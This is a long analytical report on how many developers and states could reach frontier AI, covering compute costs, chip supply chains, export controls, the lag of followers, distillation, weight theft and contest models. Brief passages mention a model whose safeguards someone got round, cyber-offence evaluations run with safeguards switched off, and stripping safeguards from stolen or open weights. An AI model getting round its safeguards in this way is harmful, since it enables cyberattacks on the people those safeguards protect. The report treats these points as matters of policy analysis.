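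This puts useful AI within reach of many more actors. Using a model can be cheaper still. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026 that a leading model's full attempt at a simulated attack on a company's network cost about £65, though no public model completed the attack. An actor that only wants to do damage, or to run its own government's paperwork without foreign help, may need only a model that was at the frontier three years ago.

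The saving doesn't help a follower reach the frontier if the leader benefits from it too. If one developer spends $1 billion and another $100 million, and a new method doubles what each dollar buys, both get twice as much and the gap is still tenfold. The leader usually spends the saving on a more capable model. In the worked example, the $400 million run of 2026 would cost about $18 million to repeat in 2029, well within the start-up's budget, but by then the frontier run costs $5.5 billion.

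If some fixed level of AI were enough to gain a decisive advantage, the cost of reaching that level would keep falling until many actors could afford it, unless someone used or blocked the advantage first. Followers who could copy the leader's models or methods would save even more.

### Chips and their supply chain

Very few companies can make the chips that AI needs. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compares market concentration at each step of the supply chain using the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the firms' market shares. A market split equally among ten firms would score 1,000 and a monopoly 10,000, and American regulators call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

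| Step | Main suppliers | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI models | largest provider has 19% | about 1,150 |
| Cloud computing | top three have 63% | 1,410 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging, which joins memory to processors | TSMC of Taiwan has 90% | 8,100 |
| Machines that print the finest circuits | ASML of the Netherlands has 100% | about 10,000 |

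Factories in Taiwan make 92 per cent of the most advanced processors. Akimitsu concludes that people debating competition in AI are focusing on the wrong part of the industry, because models are the least concentrated part. That is true of the models people choose on OpenRouter, the platform that supplied his usage data, but many people are satisfied with something cheaper than the best model, so the low concentration score is little evidence that frontier models are easy to build.

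A newcomer doesn't need to own any of these factories if it can buy what they make. Because of the bottlenecks, an American start-up has to pay high prices and wait for supply. Memory rose from 52 per cent of the cost of AI chip components in early 2024 to 63 per cent, according to Epoch AI's figures from May 2026. The same bottlenecks can prevent a state from building frontier AI at all if the suppliers refuse to sell to it. Even the United States could not make its most advanced chips without Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories.

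The chip supply chain starts with minerals such as gallium, a metal that some chips need in tiny amounts. China produces about 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium. If gallium made up a thousandth of a chip's cost, a tenfold rise in its price would raise the chip's cost by less than 1 per cent. But without gallium, a manufacturer could not make the chip at all. China began requiring licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024. Akimitsu points out that gallium is a by-product of common aluminium ores, so other countries could produce it if they built the refineries.

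### Data centres and electricity

Developers measure a computing site by the number of Nvidia H100 chips, a standard model from the early 2020s, that would do the same work. In September 2024, the largest site in the world had the computing power of 100,000 H100s. Since August 2024, the computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI. By November 2026, Colossus 2, built in Tennessee by Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, had the computing power of more than a million H100s.

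At Colossus 2's efficiency, the equivalent of 100,000 H100s would draw about 85 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a typical building cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, so such a cluster would cost a little under $4 billion. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* lists a more expensive site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, China, where Huawei has about 112,000 of its own chips, drawing 170 megawatts and costing $6.4 billion. Those chips have the combined computing power of only 81,000 H100s.

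The largest AI data centers need as much electricity as a city. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the computing equipment at New Carlisle, which Amazon built for Anthropic, can draw about 1,037 megawatts. Colossus 2 can draw 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's site at Abilene can draw 824. For comparison, San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Microsoft plans a site of more than 2,200 megawatts in Wisconsin by 2028. The data center figures are estimates from satellite images, permits and company statements, and Epoch expects about one in five to be off by a factor of more than 1.4.

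The price of electricity is a minor obstacle. Epoch AI modelled an American data centre with one gigawatt of computing equipment. On its assumptions about prices and use, the data centre would cost about $8.5 billion a year, including depreciation of the equipment, and electricity would make up about $600 million of that. Paying the European industrial price for electricity, which is roughly twice the American one, would raise the total by only about 7 per cent.

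Getting a grid connection is harder. Akimitsu reports that a new American power station typically waits about five years to join the grid, up from less than two in 2008, and that new transmission lines can take four to eight years. Some developers avoid the wait by generating their own power. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) found that developers of the largest proposed sites plan to run them without any grid connection. Local opposition may still delay these sites. In an American survey that Woodward and Rogoyski cite, opposition to nearby data centres rose by 12 percentage points in four months of 2026.

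The United States and China together have about 90 per cent of the computing power used for frontier AI, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. The American share seems likely to grow, since the Uptime Institute found that North America had 80 per cent of the power planned in proposals from 2025. Companies rather than governments own most of the largest systems, according to an Epoch AI study described in ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center*. A government that wanted to use a company's system would have to rent or seize it.

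### Capital and revenue

Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion to build and equip. Its owner must also keep replacing the chips. If the equipment lasts seven years, the centre costs about $7 billion a year. If better chips make it obsolete after three years, the centre costs about $13 billion a year. A state that bought one enormous cluster as a prestige project would therefore fall behind within a few years unless it kept buying new chips.

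Developers can avoid much of the initial expense by renting data centers. Amazon owns the site at New Carlisle, and Oracle owns the one at Abilene that OpenAI uses. Anthropic uses Colossus 1, which belongs to its competitor SpaceXAI. Renting lets a company with good prospects but little property work at the frontier. It also makes that company dependent on the owner, who might prefer to keep the chips if it thought a decisive advantage was close.

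Investors have so far been willing to pay for rapid growth. Anthropic raised $65 billion in one funding round in May 2026, and OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute that year, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. In August 2026, Epoch AI concluded in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* that finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to further growth, even though the planned projects cost far more than the developers' profits.

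However, there are signs that AI spending is becoming hard to sustain. Epoch AI projected in June that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts AI capital spending at close to $1 trillion a year, so if it kept doubling, it would soon take up a noticeable share of the world economy. Woodward and Rogoyski think the developers are commercially fragile because they depend on investors' confidence.

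Revenue helps the leaders stay ahead. In *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, Marciniak (2026) describes a loop in which more compute produces better models, which attract customers, whose payments buy more compute. A newcomer has to pay for its first frontier model before the loop can start. Anthropic's revenue did not yet cover its spending in 2025. The company spent about $9.7 billion, while Epoch AI's sources projected revenue of $4.5 billion. Investors covered the difference, presumably because its existing customers made later profits believable.

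Chinese developers have less of this support. Six leading Chinese AI firms together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI, though the Chinese government could make up the difference.

Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* sets out the natural starting assumption that the leading American AI developers' revenue growth will slow as they approach the size of the world's largest companies. If revenue growth slowed while training costs kept rising at the old rate, some of today's developers would have to drop out. If the leaders slowed their spending instead, the frontier would become a little easier to reach.

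### Staff, data and know-how

AI developers spend less on staff than on compute. Epoch AI estimates that compute accounts for between 57 and 70 per cent of total spending at each of Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai. Leading developers also have few employees for their income. In May 2026, Anthropic was earning about $14 million a year per employee and OpenAI about $6.5 million. People who have already worked on very large training runs are scarce, but a rich company can hire some of them from its competitors.

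Most states would find recruitment harder. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that a country starting with little expertise cannot recruit a whole research workforce from abroad, however much it pays. The United States has long relied on foreign researchers, but it is losing some of this advantage. Stanford's AI Index reported that the number of AI researchers and developers moving there had fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, and by 80 per cent in 2025 alone.

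Secrecy probably cannot exclude newcomers for long, because researchers take ideas with them when they change employers. Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, in *Old Moats for New Models*, expect neither secrecy nor patents to keep them out for long. They point out that Google and Amazon dominated search and online retail even though competitors understood their technology well enough. In their view, the lasting barriers are the resources a rival needs to use an idea, including compute, large stores of unpublished data, and the information a model's users generate, which its developer can use to improve the next version.

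A lack of user data would hinder a government laboratory more than a large technology firm, which already has millions of customers. How much this matters at the frontier is unclear, since developers also make artificial training data and can train on the outputs of other companies' models. Woodward and Rogoyski give more weight to practical know-how, which they think money alone cannot buy. The two views are compatible if published ideas are easy to copy but the skill of keeping a huge training run going is not. Bostrom's argument that secrecy favours large groups would then still apply, but mostly to the practical details.

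### Export controls and other laws

Export controls are a barrier that one contender imposes on another. They work best on goods that the target cannot make and nobody else will sell to it, which is why the United States started with chips. In October 2022 it tightened its limits on selling China advanced chips and the machines that make them, and it later extended the rules to countries that might pass these goods on to China.

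In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration announced a much broader scheme that would give eighteen close allies easy access to chips, give countries under arms embargoes almost none, and cap sales to the rest. The scheme also restricted exports of the parameters of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Trump administration cancelled it in May 2025, before its main rules took effect. The Trump administration also allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, a more powerful chip than the H100, in return for 25 per cent of the proceeds, as ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America* explains.

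Huawei's site at Horinger gives some idea of how the chip controls affect China. For the same computing work, it needs about two and a half times as much electricity as Colossus 2 and costs roughly twice as much as a typical site in Epoch AI's data. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts its total capacity at 7 per cent of Colossus 2's, though China can partly compensate by building more sites. This is only one site, but it suggests that the controls make frontier AI much more expensive for China without making it impossible.

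Export controls may also create the independent rival they are meant to prevent. Woodward and Rogoyski draw a comparison with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal for years and kept the ability to deny service in a crisis. Europe and China eventually built their own systems, and Russia revived an old one. Controls on software have a worse record. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict exports of strong encryption, but people could copy the programs at almost no cost, and the government had largely given up by 2000. Chips are much harder to copy, so controls on them should last longer than controls on models.

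In June 2026 the United States nevertheless applied export controls to running AI models for the first time. The Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence before giving any foreigner access to its Mythos and Fable models, reportedly because someone had found a way round their safeguards. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Foreign customers regained access to the more widely used model on 1 July. Such an order does not stop another country from training its own model, but if developers come to rely on AI for their research, losing access to the best models will slow them down.

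Some countries get access to export-controlled chips by accepting American terms. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI since early 2024, far more than the hypothetical state in the table could afford, and won American backing for a five-gigawatt site. In exchange, it agreed to limit its cooperation with China. Its spending brought it close to the frontier, but the US government could still cut off its chips.

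Domestic law has been a weaker barrier. An American executive order of June 2026 set up a standing process for the government to review frontier models before release. A delay could badly hurt a company that needs customers, but a project that planned to use its AI in secret would not need permission to release it. If the government itself were the contender, it would learn from the review which models were worth taking over.

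### What money can buy quickly

A developer with enough money can put up buildings and install chips quickly. Colossus 2 went from no computing capacity in February 2025 to the equivalent of about 280,000 H100s by October. A well-funded developer can also hire staff within months, and rent existing data centres in that time if capacity is available, but Marciniak notes that established firms often reserve that capacity years ahead.

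Other barriers take years to overcome, even for an actor with unlimited funds. A country that cannot buy advanced chips would have to reproduce work now divided among a few firms in the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. A developer that wants large amounts of grid power must wait for new power stations and transmission lines. The European Union, for example, hopes to raise €200 billion for AI, part of which would pay for four or five centres of about 100,000 chips each, but it would still have to import the chips.

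Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that no state except the United States and China is on a believable path to building frontier AI independently. Their conclusion doesn't settle how quickly a new company could start competing from within either country, where it can rent compute and buy many of the chips it needs. The difficulty of building independently also makes existing projects more valuable to latecomers. A government with the legal power or military force to seize a data centre on its territory could skip years of construction, though it would still need the staff to cooperate.

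## How many developers are at or near the frontier, and how do the rest catch up?

In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were almost level at the top of a leading public index of AI capability, and at least seven other developers were within about ten months of them. The number is much higher if it includes everyone trying to build general AI, and lower if it counts countries instead of developers. Followers stay close partly by reusing work the leaders paid for, so it is uncertain how many could ever take the lead.

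### Projects, developers and countries

The widest counts include every project trying to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can reason across a wide range of subjects. Baum (2017), in *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, found 45 active projects. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020), in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, searched more databases and found 72 projects in 37 countries. Most of the increase came from the better method, since they concluded that 70 projects had already existed in 2017, 57 of which were still active in 2020. They regard 72 as a minimum because they relied on public information and searched mainly in English.

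Most of the 72 were never likely to be contenders. The largest projects had over a hundred times as many staff as the smallest. The four largest were OpenAI, Google's DeepMind and two Swiss academic projects, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project. Neither Swiss project is a leading AI developer today. Only nine projects had identifiable military connections, mostly through basic research. Fitzgerald and colleagues found no large government project, which they took as a sign that no government was then aggressively pursuing general AI for strategic advantage. However, their search of public sources could have missed a secret project.

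Counting the developers near the frontier requires a measure of capability. Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. The table gives each leading developer's best score in data through June 2026.

| Developer | Country | Best-scoring model | Score | Points behind the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
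| OpenAI | United States | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | 0 |
| Anthropic | United States | Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | 0.3 |
| Google | United States | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | 6.2 |
| Meta | United States | Muse Spark | 154.6 | 6.7 |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.2 | 8.1 |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.2 | 152.7 | 8.6 |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K2.6 | 151.4 | 9.9 |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 149.7 | 11.6 |
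| SpaceXAI | United States | Grok 4.3 Beta | 148.9 | 12.4 |

Between August 2025 and April 2026, the top score rose by 11.3 points, or about 1.3 points a month. At that rate, two developers were within a month of the top, four were within six months and nine were within ten. There may be others, since models with too few test results get no score. The scores are also uncertain. The plausible range for Meta's Muse Spark, about 151 to 162, includes both leaders' scores.

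Anthropic, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Elon Musk's AI company all started between the 2020 survey and 2023, so newcomers could still get near the frontier within a few years. Firms founded later may only need more time, or the rising cost of training may now keep them out.

Governments sometimes count developers by training compute, as the cancelled American export scheme did with its threshold of 10²⁶ operations. This method includes developers that use a lot of compute, whether or not they are at the frontier. SpaceXAI's Grok 4 used an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ operations, far more than estimated for most of its competitors. Six months later, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher with roughly a ninetieth of that compute. A threshold of 10²⁵ operations would include at least OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and SpaceXAI but leave out DeepSeek, whose V4-Pro falls just below it. Nobody outside the companies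 has reliable compute figures for many of the newest American models.

Akimitsu also measures how concentrated the field is by applying the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which sums the squares of percentage shares, to the number of frontier models each developer releases. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized developers that would produce the same index. If three developers released 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the models, the index would be 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800, equivalent to a field of about 2.6 equal-sized developers.

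Akimitsu's concentration index for developers was about 490 in 2025, equivalent to about 20 equal firms. The index for countries rose from about 2,977 in 2023, equivalent to 3.4 equal countries, to about 5,539 in 2026, equivalent to 1.8. The 2026 figure covers only 23 models released by July, so it may change considerably. In 2025, the last full year, Chinese organisations released 79 of 164 models and American organisations released 68. Those two shares alone give an index of about 4,040, equivalent to at most 2.5 equal countries.

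These figures count every release equally, regardless of the model's quality, so a firm that releases ten middling models adds more to Akimitsu's count than a firm that releases one model better than all the others. China was ahead of the United States in releases in 2025, but Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Twenty equal firms is therefore far too high an estimate of how many could gain a decisive advantage, and even 1.8 equal countries may be too high.

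### How long a lead lasts

OpenAI's GPT-4 held the top score for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024 and was the first of 17 models to lead between then and June 2026. Epoch AI finds that half of the 17 stayed on top for about seven weeks or less. OpenAI's o1 led the longest of them, at 98 days.

First place changes hands between companies less often than these figures suggest, because a developer's new model can replace its own earlier one at the top. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days until o1 replaced it, and the company held first place for more than six months without a break. By the scores in the June 2026 data, OpenAI had the top model for all of the preceding year except about three weeks in late 2025, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro led.

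Many of these leads were tiny. The ranking counts any increase in the top score as a change of leader, even if it could be measurement error, and counting only clear increases would make some leads last longer. Scores also change slightly whenever the index adds new tests. The record is good evidence that no developer has pulled far ahead with a released model since GPT-4, but weaker evidence that any developer can take first place, since one company has held it most of the time and no Chinese developer has held it.

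### How far behind the followers are

Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model. People can use a closed model only through its developer or a firm the developer has chosen. In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. An earlier estimate, covering 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

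To get this figure, they took the best open model available on each day and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, they recalculated the index many times from random samples of the test results, and counted the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in as few as 5 per cent of the comparisons. When they instead required the open model's score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months. The average gap in capability was 8 points, which at 1.3 points a month also comes to about six months. Six months is therefore a better estimate than four of how long followers took to match the leaders' released models.

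The measured lag also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, on which Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 only 3.4 months after GPT-5.4 was released. On Epoch AI's index, GLM-5.2 is 3.5 points below GPT-5.4, and the first closed model to reach GLM-5.2's score was Gemini 3 Pro, seven months earlier. Both lags measure how long a follower took to reach a level of capability that the leaders had already passed. They don't show how far ahead the leaders are by then, and on the Artificial Analysis index Claude Fable 5 was already at 60 when GLM-5.2 reached 51.

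Other estimates fall in a similar range. The AI newsletter Interconnects puts the lag at roughly three to seven months since early 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models trail by about seven months at working out from photographs how to assemble furniture. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, gives a lag of four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on hacking tasks, compared with the six to ten months the institute measured through most of 2025.

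China's lag behind the US differs slightly from the lag of open models behind closed ones, because some Chinese developers keep their best models closed and some American developers release open models. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

Public tests probably make the followers look better than they are. Open models tend to do worse than closed ones on tests with private questions, perhaps because open-model developers put more effort into raising scores on the public ones. Interconnects also says that evaluators usually run models in simple, standard software, whereas developers train them to work inside more elaborate tools. This mismatch could hide strengths of open or closed models.

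Followers also lag further behind on some tasks than their average scores suggest. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, a newer Moonshot model, on 41 flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it scored 32 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for the previous best open model. The leading American models averaged about 76 per cent, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, at which an attacker can run any code on the target, while the best closed models reached it on about 20 of the 41 flaws.

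The evaluators also tested whether the models could attack a simulated company network. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and the strongest closed models in six or seven of ten. If an attacker needed three such successes in a row, and each attempt was independent, Kimi K3 would succeed about once in a thousand tries and the closed models about once in four. A moderate gap on each task can therefore become a very large one in a long operation. The evaluators had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers could not have got those results.

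### Ideas, staff and borrowed models

Followers can use published methods to skip some of the leader's experiments, and they can learn which direction is worth trying even from an unexplained success. A leaked Google memo from 2023, which Woodward and Rogoyski mention, claimed that frontier developers had "no moat". It was an early statement of the view that nothing fundamental stops one laboratory from overtaking another.

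Efficiency gains also help followers, but mainly those willing to stay well behind the leader. If better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result every eight months, a follower that waits two years can repeat the leader's work with an eighth of the compute. A follower that waits only four months saves less than a third.

Researchers who change employers take unpublished knowledge with them, including details of unannounced projects. Meta set up a new AI laboratory in 2025 after its Llama 4 models disappointed users. In April 2026 its Muse Spark model came within about 3.3 points of the best model then available, a gap equal to two or three months of progress. Meta also had vast compute and money, so its recovery is evidence of what staff can do with both. A firm that has money but no data centres can rent them, but renting adds no knowledge of how to use the compute.

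An open-weight model gives a follower a finished product that it can run, adjust with further training, strip of safeguards or use to help with research, and nobody can recall the copies. The follower still needs hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, loading a single copy would take 2.8 terabytes, the combined memory of 35 H100 chips, and running it would take more. A small company could rent that many chips, but it would need thousands of times more to have a large population of running copies.

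This route also depends on others continuing to release their models. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that China could restrict its firms' future models, for instance after someone used one to attack Chinese interests. A country that had built no models of its own could then keep using those it had already downloaded, but it would get no new ones.

### DeepSeek and the six-million-dollar model

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that reasons step by step before answering. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) says that R1 matched or beat OpenAI's o1 at a reported training cost of under $6 million. Anthropic's chief executive had predicted in 2024 that frontier runs would cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2025 or 2026. Grogan treats the thousandfold difference as proof that high training costs never protected the leaders.

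The $6 million covers only the final training run of V3, the model from which DeepSeek developed R1. DeepSeek calculated the figure by pricing about 2.8 million chip-hours at an assumed rent of $2 each. The company said that this excluded earlier research and trial runs. It also excluded salaries and the cost of buying a cluster of chips instead of renting one for a single run. If final runs took the same share of research compute at DeepSeek as at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, DeepSeek's research compute would have cost between $26 million and $60 million, and the whole programme would have cost more.

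GPT-4 is a fairer comparison than a forecast because it was a finished model. DeepSeek released V3 twenty-one months after GPT-4 and used about a sixth of the compute, roughly the reduction that better algorithms alone should have produced in that time. V3 also scored higher in Epoch AI's data, 133 to GPT-4's 126, so DeepSeek did beat the trend, but by far less than a factor of a thousand.

DeepSeek V3's methods are well known. Grogan lists three: the model uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at each step, it stores many numbers in a less precise format that takes up less memory, and its developers chose a nearly ideal amount of training data for a model of its size. DeepSeek described all three in public reports, and several of the techniques originally came from American researchers. The leading developers could therefore use them too.

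DeepSeek has since lost ground. Its updated R1 was about 5 points behind the best model of the time in May 2025, V3.2 was 7 points behind in December 2025, and V4-Pro was nearly 12 points behind in April 2026. DeepSeek's training compute roughly tripled in the sixteen months between V3 and V4-Pro. According to an estimate Grogan cites, training compute across frontier models grew four- to fivefold every year. Export controls on chips are one likely reason for the difference.

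Other followers have taken DeepSeek's place. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) even claims that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, whereas Z.ai's GLM 5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 can do many of the programming tasks that earn Anthropic its revenue. DeepSeek is good evidence that a well-run follower can get close to the frontier cheaply, but it also shows that such a follower may not stay close.

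### Distillation

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model a large number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. If the answers include reasoning steps, the weaker model can learn those too. Distillation is much cheaper than finding good answers by trial and error, and the stronger model's developer may mistake the questions for those of an ordinary customer.

Some followers have caught up too quickly for better algorithms alone to explain it. Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months after its release, using an estimated eleventh of the training compute. At the usual rate, algorithmic progress would have cut the compute needed by only about 40 per cent in that time. Distillation, unusually good engineering or heavy preparation for public tests could each account for part of the difference. The compute figure for GPT-5 is also speculative,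 so the comparison doesn't show that Moonshot distilled anyone's model.

A distilled model learns only from the questions its developer asks a stronger model and the answers that model gives. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is so far behind in hacking. If American models refuse to write attack code, for example, a model trained on their answers would see few examples of it. Followers may therefore have the most trouble distilling the skills that matter most in a struggle for power.

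Leading developers can also make distillation harder by limiting each customer's queries, hiding the model's reasoning or refusing to serve some countries. The June 2026 US order that cut off foreigners' access to two Anthropic models would have had this effect if it had lasted. Competitors cannot distill a model that its developer does not let outsiders use.

### Stolen models

A thief who copies a model's weights, the file of trained parameters, immediately gets all of the model's capabilities. The thief might be an outside hacker, a bribed employee or a foreign intelligence service. Unlike distillation, theft can work on a model that nobody outside the company has used, and the thief can remove the model's safeguards afterwards.

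Someone who steals a model's weights doesn't get the training data, the experimental records or the staff who know why the model works. Suppose a follower six months behind steals the leader's newest model on the day it is finished. The gap closes that day, but begins to open again as the leader trains a successor. The follower can delay this by using the stolen model in its own research, or by stealing the successor too. If the follower is a state with more chips than the leader, it could run more copies of the model and get more research out of it. Theft could then produce a new front-runner that no public index would show.

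A company's best defence against theft may be to give fewer people access to the model, though that slows its own work. Theft would add contenders without public warning, since neither the thief nor the victim has much reason to announce it.

### Models that stay inside the company

All the measured lags compare released models, and developers can hold their best ones back. In spring 2026 Anthropic reported that a preview of its most advanced model had on its own found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser. Woodward and Rogoyski say that in June the company was offering the more specialised of its two controlled models only to approved American institutions. In May Google had an unreleased mathematical research system, and OpenAI later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behaviour in safety tests.

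Suppose a follower matches each of the leader's releases six months later. If the leader releases its models three months after finishing them and the follower releases its own after one month, the gap between their best models is eight months. A follower that waited longer than the leader would be less than six months behind, and a secret state project might be even closer.

The measured lag could shrink while the leaders pulled further ahead, if they stopped releasing their best models. If OpenAI and Anthropic stopped releasing models tomorrow, followers would match their last public models within about half a year, and the index would show a tie. Meanwhile, the two companies might keep improving at the same speed, or faster if they used the freed computing power for research. A falling lag is therefore reassuring only while the leaders are still releasing their best work. Security researchers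 and governments with early access can partly check whether they are, but people who rely on the public index cannot.

Withholding models from release loses the leader revenue, so a company that depends on customers can't do it indefinitely. It also deprives followers of the outputs they need for distillation and of clues about what works. A well-funded leader could therefore widen its real lead this way. Followers would then have to rely on the leader's departing staff, theft or their own research.

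### Copying and overtaking

A developer that only copies cannot get ahead of the developer it copies from. If the frontier rises by 1.3 points a month and a follower reproduces each advance after six months, the follower will stay about 8 points behind. It can shorten the lag by adding its own discoveries. If these are worth two months of progress, it will be four months behind. To overtake, it must add discoveries worth more than six months of progress, and once in front it can no longer advance by copying.

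Copying lowers the cost of approaching the frontier much more than the cost of leading it, because taking the lead still requires the compute, staff and research budget that copying was supposed to save. Anthropic and Google, the developers that caught up with OpenAI, both ran large research programmes of their own and had access to far more compute than DeepSeek or Moonshot.

Even so, a state may not need to lead in AI to be a contender, since its factories and soldiers can make up for a slightly weaker model. A lag of seven months is therefore a more serious handicap for Moonshot, which has no army, than for China, at least while progress continues at its present speed.

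Followers also make it harder for the leader to dominate. If an open model can find most of the security flaws that the newest closed model finds, its users can repair many of them before an attack. The lag on the hardest tasks still matters, since an attacker needs only one flaw that the defender's model missed. How much a six-month-old model protects its users depends on whether the leader has since gained a new kind of ability or only become more reliable at the old tasks.

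## What do economic models of a race say about how many will compete?

In an all-pay contest, every competitor spends money or effort it cannot recover, but only the winner gets a prize. Architects who lose a design competition, for example, never get back the months they spent on their drawings. An AI developer that loses a race likewise cannot recover the cost of its training runs, so economists have used all-pay contests to work out which developers would compete. A developer that expects to lose does better to save its money, so even an enormous prize may attract only a few competitors.

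### A race that only the strongest team enters

Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, apply this idea to AI. (A journal published a revised version in 2020.) The first team to build AGI gets a prize worth 1, and the others get nothing. If a team makes effort *x* and its only rival makes effort *y*, the team's probability of winning is

*p* = *a* × *x* / (*b* + *x* + *y*)

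Here *a* is the highest probability of success that the team's technology allows, and *b* measures how difficult the research is for that team. A team with no rivals may still fail because of *b*. Each unit of effort costs the team *c*, measured as a fraction of the prize.

Each team makes its chance of winning as high as it can without losing money on average, so *p* must be at least *cx*. Dividing by *x* and rearranging gives *x* + *y* ≤ *a*/*c* − *b*. The right-hand side, which Naudé and Dimitri call the competition coefficient, is the highest combined effort at which the team still breaks even. The team with the higher coefficient can push the total past its rival's limit and still break even, so the rival stays out.

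Suppose the prize is worth $100 billion, and *a* is 0.4 and *b* is 2 for both Red and Blue. A unit of effort costs Red $5 billion and Blue $6.25 billion. Red's coefficient is 0.4/0.05 − 2 = 6, and Blue's is 4.4. Red makes six units of effort, spending $30 billion for a 30 per cent chance of $100 billion. Blue would lose money by making any effort, so it stays out, as it would even with a coefficient of 5.9.

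The result is the same with more teams. Only those tied for the highest coefficient compete, and they can divide the effort among themselves in any way. Naudé and Dimitri conclude that the number of competitors is unlikely ever to be very large, because AGI is so hard to build. In their equations, however, the weaker teams stay out because another team has a higher coefficient. Difficulty alone keeps a team out only if it makes that team's coefficient zero or negative, in which case the team would not compete even without a rival.

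The prediction also depends on what the best team wants. If Red maximised its profit instead of its chance of winning, it would make only two units of effort when alone, which would leave room for Blue to compete. Once Blue responded, Red would spend $6.4 billion for an 8 per cent chance of winning, and Blue would spend $19.5 billion for about a 20 per cent chance. Blue would be more likely to win despite being less efficient, because it is willing to give up all its expected profit. Similarly, a government that wanted power could beat a better commercial laboratory.

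### Second prizes, taxes and government contracts

A team that fails to build a dominant AI may still build something valuable. Naudé and Dimitri account for this with an intermediate prize that more than one team can win. If that prize were worth $20 billion and Red's highest possible chance of getting only this prize were also 0.4, Red's coefficient would rise from 6 to 7.6. Red would increase its spending to $38 billion, and its chance of the main prize would rise from 30 to about 32 per cent. Blue's coefficient would rise too, but only to about 5.7, so Blue would still stay out.

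Naudé and Dimitri accept that intermediate prizes make AGI more likely and public control more urgent, but they still want governments to offer them, by commissioning advanced AI and making safety features a condition of the contract. Public buyers could also get firms to cooperate, as the European Union's "innovation partnerships" are meant to do. They would prefer a coalition of governments to lead the work, which they say would amount to nationalising AGI. Naudé, Gries and Dimitri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Races as Innovation Contests*, again stress that teams' goals and a possible second prize may matter a great deal.

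The other main proposal is a tax on the winner that depends on how safe its AI is. A government would score the AI's friendliness from 0 to 1, and the winner would keep that fraction of the prize, so a score of 0.7 would mean a 30 per cent tax. If Red expected a 50 per cent tax, it would cut its spending from $30 billion to $10 billion, and its chance of success would fall to 20 per cent. If it expected a 75 per cent tax, it would give up.

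Naudé and Dimitri admit that firms can move profits to tax havens and that governments would ultimately have to coordinate. A more basic problem is that the winner of a decisive strategic advantage could refuse to pay. A tax on the prize can therefore deter only projects that expect to remain under a government's authority. A tax on chips would work better against projects that expect to escape that authority, because the government would collect it before the race ended.

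### When weaker teams still enter

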